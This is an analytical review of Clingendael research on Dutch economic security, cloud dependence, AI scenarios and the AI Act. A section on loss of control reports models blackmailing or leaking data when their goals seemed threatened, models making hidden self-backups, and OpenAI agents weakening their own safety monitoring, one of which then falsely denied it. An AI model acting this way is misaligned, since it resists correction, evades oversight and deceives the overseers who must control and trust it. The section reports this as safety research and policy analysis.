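The other headline figure is that almost nine in ten companies saw risks. They answered this question after reading the ministry's definition, which describes economic security as resilience to risks from international business and geopolitics. The question asked about any "risks or challenges" that could affect the company now or in the future. That is hard to rule out, and only 7% said no. Some companies may have recognised the danger only once the survey described it, so the two figures don't necessarily show that companies understand the danger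 but lack the word for it.

More useful are the answers about particular parts of the business, which 72 companies gave:

| Area | See a risk | Have taken measures |
|---|---|---|
| Information and data security | 74% | 67% |
| Cybersecurity | 65% | 68% |
| Supply chains | 61% | 38% |
| Intellectual property and trade secrets | 53% | 46% |
| Investments, mergers and acquisitions | 32% | 19% |
| Procurement and tenders | 28% | 24% |
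| Staff policy | 22% | 31% |
| Physical security | 19% | 25% |

The gap stands out for supply chains, where about 44 companies saw a risk and about 27 had done something about it. Even in a random sample of this size, each percentage in the table could easily be off by 11 points, so the smaller gaps may not reflect real differences. The supply chain gap is large enough to take seriously, and it fits with the 55% of companies that were considering future measures in this area. Cost was the most common obstacle, at 67%, followed by time and lack of knowledge.

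Self-reported answers are good evidence of what managers worry about and what help they want. In this survey, 88% wanted the government to point out and explain risks, while only 23% wanted personal advice. The answers are weaker evidence of what companies have done. A manager can count one meeting about suppliers as a "measure", and may be tempted to look well prepared in a survey for a ministry. When the researchers asked what companies had done in response to geopolitical events, the most common answer was looking into or investing in European alternatives to American cloud services. That is encouraging for the programme's cloud proposals, but some of these companies may have only looked into the alternatives, which takes much less commitment than switching.

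The researchers also compared their results with a survey of 100 Japanese companies, 99% of which knew the term "economic security". Japan has had a law on the subject since 2022, which may well be part of the reason. The boardroom comparison is less convincing. The researchers concluded that Dutch boards paid markedly less attention to geopolitics, because 43% discussed it at least monthly while 89% of Japanese companies discussed it "always, often or sometimes". But another 41% of Dutch companies discussed it quarterly, which most people would call "sometimes". Including them brings the Dutch figure to 84%, close to Japan's.

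The researchers want to repeat the survey every year. If the same companies answered the same questions each time, they could see whether the companies that planned to change suppliers had done so.

### Policies and standards elsewhere

The survey brief recommended that the government consider incentives such as tax advantages, drawing on the programme's earlier comparison of economic security policies in eleven countries. Clingendael's *Exploring Economic Security Toolkits* (2025) groups these policies under "protect", "promote" and "partner", and picks out examples for the Dutch to learn from, including Japan's Economic Security Council, France's work on economic intelligence and Finland's close cooperation with business. The 2023 report had already praised Finland, where companies voluntarily work with the government to secure supplies. But Finland has long prepared for a crisis with Russia,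 and Dutch companies may not cooperate as readily without a similar threat nearby.

The programme has also studied China's influence on technical standards, the specifications that let equipment from different manufacturers work together. A country whose companies help write a standard can steer it towards technology they already have. In a 2025 report, Gomes and Okano-Heijmans found the EU's 2022 strategy on standards fragmented and short of resources, and warned that Europe could lose influence over rules for everything from digital communications to car chips. The programme's earlier chapter on EU policy in *China's Digital Power* was part of the work of Digital Power China, a consortium of European researchers.

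### Objections to digital sovereignty

Critics of the sovereignty agenda question its cost and the size of the danger. ECIPE (2024), a Brussels think tank that favours open trade, complained of "knee-jerk defensiveness" about foreign companies' share of the European cloud market. It wanted the EU to encourage competition and new technology instead of trying to catch up with existing services. The concern is reasonable, because a hospital that has to choose a European cloud may pay more for fewer functions, and a supplier with guaranteed customers has less reason to improve.

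Clingendael's researchers partly agree. In 2023 Okano-Heijmans and colleagues criticised the Netherlands and the EU for adopting protective measures quickly while doing too little to build up industry and offer other countries something concrete. They warned that Europe could lose the support of companies and emerging economies as a result. The survey brief likewise noted that many developing countries see economic security policies, including the EU's, as protectionist, which complicates the researchers' aim of selling European technology to those countries. The researchers answer the charge of defensiveness by calling for more promotion of European industry, but promoting European cloud companies through public procurement is itself a form of protection and does little to answer the charge of protectionism.

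The critics have some evidence that the danger is overstated. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre concluded in late 2022 that American authorities almost never used the CLOUD Act to obtain European customers' data, according to the Dutch IT news site Computable. Microsoft had received twelve requests since March 2018. Clingendael's researchers replied that this meant little, because the companies still have a legal duty to cooperate. They are right that a few years with few requests are weak evidence of how a government would behave in a serious dispute. But almost any foreign supplier could become dangerous in a bad enough crisis, and Europe cannot afford to replace them all.

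The stronger reply is that access to data is only part of the problem. An American company might one day have to cut off a European customer, and the number of data requests doesn't measure that risk. For a hospital or a tax office, losing the service could do more harm than a secret request for files. This is a good argument for having a tested back-up and keeping the most sensitive systems under European control. It is a weaker argument for moving everything else, particularly since Clingendael concedes that European providers are neither the cheapest nor the easiest choice.

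## Scenarios and a company history: the work on AI risk and Europe's AI gap

Europe came to depend on American cloud services before its governments took much notice. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans (2024) wanted it to avoid the same mistake with general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of tasks. In *Decoding ChatGPT's Success*, they asked how OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, had gained such a large lead. The AIVD and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure paid for this brief, as they did for the 2025 study of AI and Dutch national security.

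### A history of OpenAI

The brief credits OpenAI's success mainly to its mission, its people and its access to capital. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 as a non-profit to build safe AI for the benefit of humanity, and this mission attracted researchers who distrusted Google. Eight of the fourteen co-founders were engineers, several of them from Google and Facebook, and many of the investors knew each other from PayPal or the start-up programme Y Combinator. Backers pledged a billion dollars at the start. After Elon Musk left in 2018 and withdrew his support, OpenAI set up a capped-profit company, and Microsoft invested 13 billion dollars between 2019 and 2023.

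Speed and a willingness to take risks also helped OpenAI. It held back its GPT-2 model for months in 2019 because people might misuse it, but in November 2022 it launched ChatGPT even though the chatbot invented academic sources and got simple sums wrong. More than a million people used ChatGPT within five days, and by August 2024 it had about 60% of the market. According to the brief, Google had not dared to test its own models outside closed settings.

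One successful company can show that an approach can work, but to find out which parts of it mattered, the researchers would have needed to study companies that had the same advantages and failed. The closest comparison in the brief is Google, which had plenty of money and had employed four of the engineers who founded OpenAI, yet launched later. This suggests that risk-taking was more important than the brief implies. OpenAI's mission may have been less important, because although it helped with hiring, ChatGPT came out after the company had moved away from its non-profit model, a change that the researchers themselves blame for the departure of several co-founders.

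Gomes and Okano-Heijmans recommended that the EU speed up development, build networks and make much more money available, through a single European capital market and perhaps joint EU debt. They also wanted Europe to pick niches where it could become indispensable, such as AI for health. OpenAI's history does little to support these ideas, though they may be good ones. The brief has better evidence in a survey of Dutch AI founders by Techleap, an organisation that supports start-ups. The founders ranked funding as their biggest challenge and regulation only sixth, although the survey dates from October 2024, when few of the AI Act's duties applied yet.

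The lesson about risk-taking is the hardest to turn into policy. The brief recommends that Europe embrace "calculated risk" and also warns about deepfakes and AI-written malware, but it doesn't specify how unfinished a European product could be when it goes on sale.

### Building the scenarios

The 2025 study shifted the focus from Europe's competitive position to its security. Gomes and colleagues used strategic foresight, a method of preparing policy by studying several plausible futures without predicting which will occur. They interviewed experts, read the literature and held a workshop with people from think tanks, the Dutch government and the AI sector. One footnote dates the workshop to 8 April 2025 and other passages date it to May, so there may have been two meetings, or one of the dates may be wrong.

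From this material the researchers drew ten observations about AI today, then picked two uncertainties. One was whether the Netherlands and other EU countries would have access to the most advanced AI. The other was how widespread AI would become, which depends partly on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal without a human command at every step. Combining the two gave four quadrants:

| | AI does not become much more widespread | AI becomes much more widespread |
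|---|---|---|
| **Europe has access** | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
| **Europe lacks access** | Not developed into a scenario | Scenario 3 |

The researchers published the three futures that differed most from the present and left out the one they thought most resembled it, in which American and Chinese companies dominate the market and the Netherlands "misses the AI boat". This makes sense if the aim is to stretch officials' imagination, but it leaves readers without a baseline for judging how much worse each scenario is than carrying on as now. The grid is also not fully consistent, since the first scenario sits on the less widespread side but assumes widespread adoption.

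In that first scenario, open-source models give criminals and terrorists as well as states access to powerful AI. Fake videos of politicians flood the European elections of 2029, and unknown attackers use AI-steered drones to hit five container ships in the port of Rotterdam. Meanwhile, Dutch companies use open models to extend their lead in farming and health technology.

The second scenario is about AI agents and a volatile balance of power. Dutch hospitals automate triage and halve the wait for a first diagnosis, while junior lawyers and programmers lose their work to agents. The Dutch government blocks a hostile bid by Google's parent company for rAIdar, a fictional Dutch maker of radar software. A cheap new weapon from the United Arab Emirates reaches Russia through China and makes Ukraine's attack drones obsolete.

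In the third scenario, only the United States and China have highly advanced AI. Washington makes the EU choose between American and Chinese technology, and the EU gives in and drops most of its rules on ethical AI. An upgrade for childcare robots then overloads the power grid and blacks out the Netherlands. Russia, which had relied on Chinese systems, loses control of its energy plants when Chinese companies send out a "security update".

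The researchers rated the impact of each scenario on the six interests in the Dutch national security strategy:

| Scenario | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: open-source AI spreads | International legal order | Territory, physical safety, economic security, ecology, social and political stability | None |
| 2: agents and rivalry | None | Territory, physical safety, economic security | Ecology, social and political stability, international legal order |
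| 3: dependence | None | None | All six interests |

The appendix gives no scoring method, and another group of experts might well have filled in the table differently. Some of the ratings are hard to reconcile with the scenarios themselves. The first scenario gets a "low" for the international legal order, although it describes autonomous weapons spreading without effective rules and the Netherlands losing some of its capacity to uphold that order. The second gets a "medium" for economic security, although it mentions studies predicting that up to half of all jobs in white-collar sectors could disappear by 2035.

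Dependence is rated the worst future, as one would expect from the programme's earlier work on cloud services, though that doesn't make the rating wrong. The scenarios show well how one problem can lead to another, such as how a software update could become a means of coercion. Because the researchers deliberately gave no probabilities, the scenarios can't show whether an official with a limited budget should worry more about drones or blackouts.

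### From the scenarios to advice

Some of the seven recommendations follow closely from the stories. Gomes and colleagues want the Netherlands and the EU to license advanced drones and humanoid robots, with registration and no-fly zones built into the software, before terrorists obtain them. They also want independent checks on software updates for any machine that can move by itself. A country could adopt both measures without first resolving debates about the future of AI.

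The researchers also call for lessons in media literacy and a rapid-alert system for disinformation. In health care, justice and welfare, they want humans to keep control wherever nobody can show that an algorithm is fair. They point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a biased risk model and weak oversight did great damage. They also propose a right to deal with a human in some settings, including a human judge in court.

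The broadest recommendation is long-term investment in strategic industries, which they call the best possible defence in all three scenarios. They want the Netherlands to raise spending on research and development from 2.23% of GDP in 2023 to at least 3%, which would bring it level with countries such as Germany and Japan. But the target covers research of every kind, and it is hard to see how a stronger chip industry would have stopped the drones in Rotterdam. The case for investment is much stronger in the third scenario, where Europe has nothing to bargain with.

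Finally, the researchers suggested a coordinating Minister of Digital Affairs under the prime minister's office. One or two officials from each ministry would staff a small office, look ahead at new technology and publish a yearly update on matters such as computing capacity and safety incidents.

Less than four months later, on 23 February 2026, the new Dutch government appointed Willemijn Aerdts to a digital post. The Government of the Netherlands' *Willemijn Aerdts* gives the English title as Minister for the Digital Economy and Sovereignty. The responsibilities it lists include a coordinating role, AI and algorithms, and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, one of the study's two clients. The Dutch Senate's profile, the Eerste Kamer's *Willemijn Aerdts*, gives a lower-ranking Dutch title, state secretary, which is a junior minister. Aerdts works at the economics ministry instead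 of under the prime minister.

The post therefore only partly resembles the proposal, and many others had asked for something similar. Two months before Clingendael did, Koning (2025) called for a Minister for Digital Affairs in *Digital decisiveness requires political vision and expertise*, written on behalf of an association of IT managers, and noted that the party GroenLinks-PvdA already backed the idea. In December the digital policy networks of four parties, including Aerdts's own D66, jointly asked for responsibility at ministerial level (Digitale Expertisenetwerken D66, VVD, GroenLinks-PvdA en CDA, 2025). The coordinating role was not new either, since the Government of the Netherlands' *Eddie van Marum* lists one for Aerdts's predecessor that also covered AI. Clingendael's researchers evidently did not think the appointment had settled the matter, as Heijmans and colleagues wrote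 in April 2026 that the Netherlands still faced the challenge of creating a government-wide structure for AI.

### Narrow AI and loss of control

Gomes and colleagues say that all recent breakthroughs have been in "narrow AI", meaning statistical models that predict outcomes in one specified domain. Yet in 2024 two of the same researchers used the term for systems with a single well-defined task, such as identifying objects in a picture, and classed ChatGPT as general-purpose. The earlier usage is better because ChatGPT can translate a letter, write code and plan a trip, and the AI Act classes such systems as general-purpose. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of scientists, is also about general-purpose AI, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

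Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would go further. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Clingendael's study explicitly excludes AGI. This limit is reasonable, but the researchers could have set it without calling today's AI narrow. The agents in their second scenario replace lawyers, graphic designers and programmers, so they are not narrow in any ordinary sense.

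The wording makes it easy to overlook the danger of an AI system acting against its operator's intentions. In the three scenarios, harm comes instead from people who misuse AI, biased systems, faulty or hostile updates, and dependence on foreign suppliers. The robots in Russia's energy plants do stop obeying their owners, but only because they are waiting for orders from Beijing. In the second scenario, American courts use AI judges that discriminate because the government deliberately chose a biased model. One of the study's ten opening observations is that "the real risk is not AI itself" but how people embed it in society.

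Negele and colleagues also cover misuse and the concentration of power in a few hands, but they add loss of control. They describe alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend, as scientifically unsolved. In experiments by Anthropic, models sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when their goals seemed under threat. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, found models making hidden backups of themselves to avoid losing power. Negele and colleagues also describe a slower loss of control, in which people depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer supervise it. Clingendael's third scenario is similar. During the blackout, a man called Sytse has to relearn how to plan a route and form an opinion.

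Events in 2026 have weakened a reasonable objection to test results of this kind, which is that they show what models can do under pressure but not what they would do in ordinary use. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month the company described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent but had no satisfying explanation.

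Clingendael's researchers could not have known about these cases in 2025. But the cases happened within a year of a study that covered the next three to five years. They involved agents that already existed, so leaving out AGI does not remove the problem.

There is still a good case for the narrower scope. Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, so most of their range falls beyond Clingendael's horizon. The two clients also needed advice they could use. An intelligence service mainly watches people and states, and a Dutch regulator can license drones but has little say over how a company in San Francisco trains its models. A long discussion of superhuman AI might have displaced the mundane but useful proposal to check software updates.

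The researchers could still have included misbehaving agents. A scenario in which a hospital's triage agent switched off its own monitoring would have fitted the time frame and led to equally practical advice to keep logs the agent can't alter, make sure staff can stop it, and report incidents to the regulator. The researchers do call for human oversight in sensitive sectors, which would help here, but they justify it by the risk of bias.

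The programme discusses alignment elsewhere, in a comparison of AI strategies by Heijmans and colleagues. They define the term in a footnote, mention that the UK's AI Security Institute works on control and alignment, and praise Singapore for bringing experts together to agree on priorities for safety research. But they mostly treat safety research as a field in which a country can excel. The programme's researchers have not yet treated an AI system that evades its operator as a threat to Dutch security in its own right.

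### Compute thresholds and the delay to the AI Act

Another of the study's ten observations is that classifying AI by computing power "will be rendered useless within a short time span". The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations, such as additions and multiplications, to train it. Developers of such models have extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. Gomes and colleagues argue that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing power, so a dangerous model could soon fall below the threshold.

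They are right that the threshold is ageing. A comment in an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons likewise cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that developers can reach the frontier with less computing power. The threshold also catches more models as training runs grow. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computing used to train the most advanced systems doubles about every six months, which means a tenfold increase in around twenty months. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the threshold counts only the computing used in training, and not the extra computing a developer can let a model use on each question to improve its answers.

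The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to its *Article 51*, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that only one of the criteria for doing so concerns computing power. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model used in biology, even though its training took only about a tenth of the threshold.

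Gomes and colleagues mention this power in a footnote, seventeen pages after predicting that the threshold would become useless. The footnote is more accurate than the prediction, because the threshold works as a first filter that needs regular adjustment. It also has the advantage of applying automatically, whereas the Commission has to notice a small but dangerous model before it can act. The bigger weakness may be that regulators must rely on developers' own figures for computing power, a problem that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in all three jurisdictions it compared.

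In 2025 the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, the Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson and a group of 45 European companies all called for some kind of pause in applying the AI Act. Gomes and colleagues also wrote in the study that such calls "should be met with strong opposition". The EU nevertheless postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

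The delay covers only part of the law, and the power to designate general-purpose models remains in place. It still undercuts some of the study's advice, because the researchers wanted Dutch authorities to prepare to enforce the high-risk rules and relied on those rules to help protect people in sectors such as health care and justice. But they never really answered the practical argument for waiting. Kristersson complained that common standards were missing, and without them a hospital or its supplier may not know how to show that a system complies. The extra time could be useful if the EU finishes the standards and regulators hire the staff they need. Until then, Dutch public bodies can write human oversight and independent checks into their contracts, as the study recommends.
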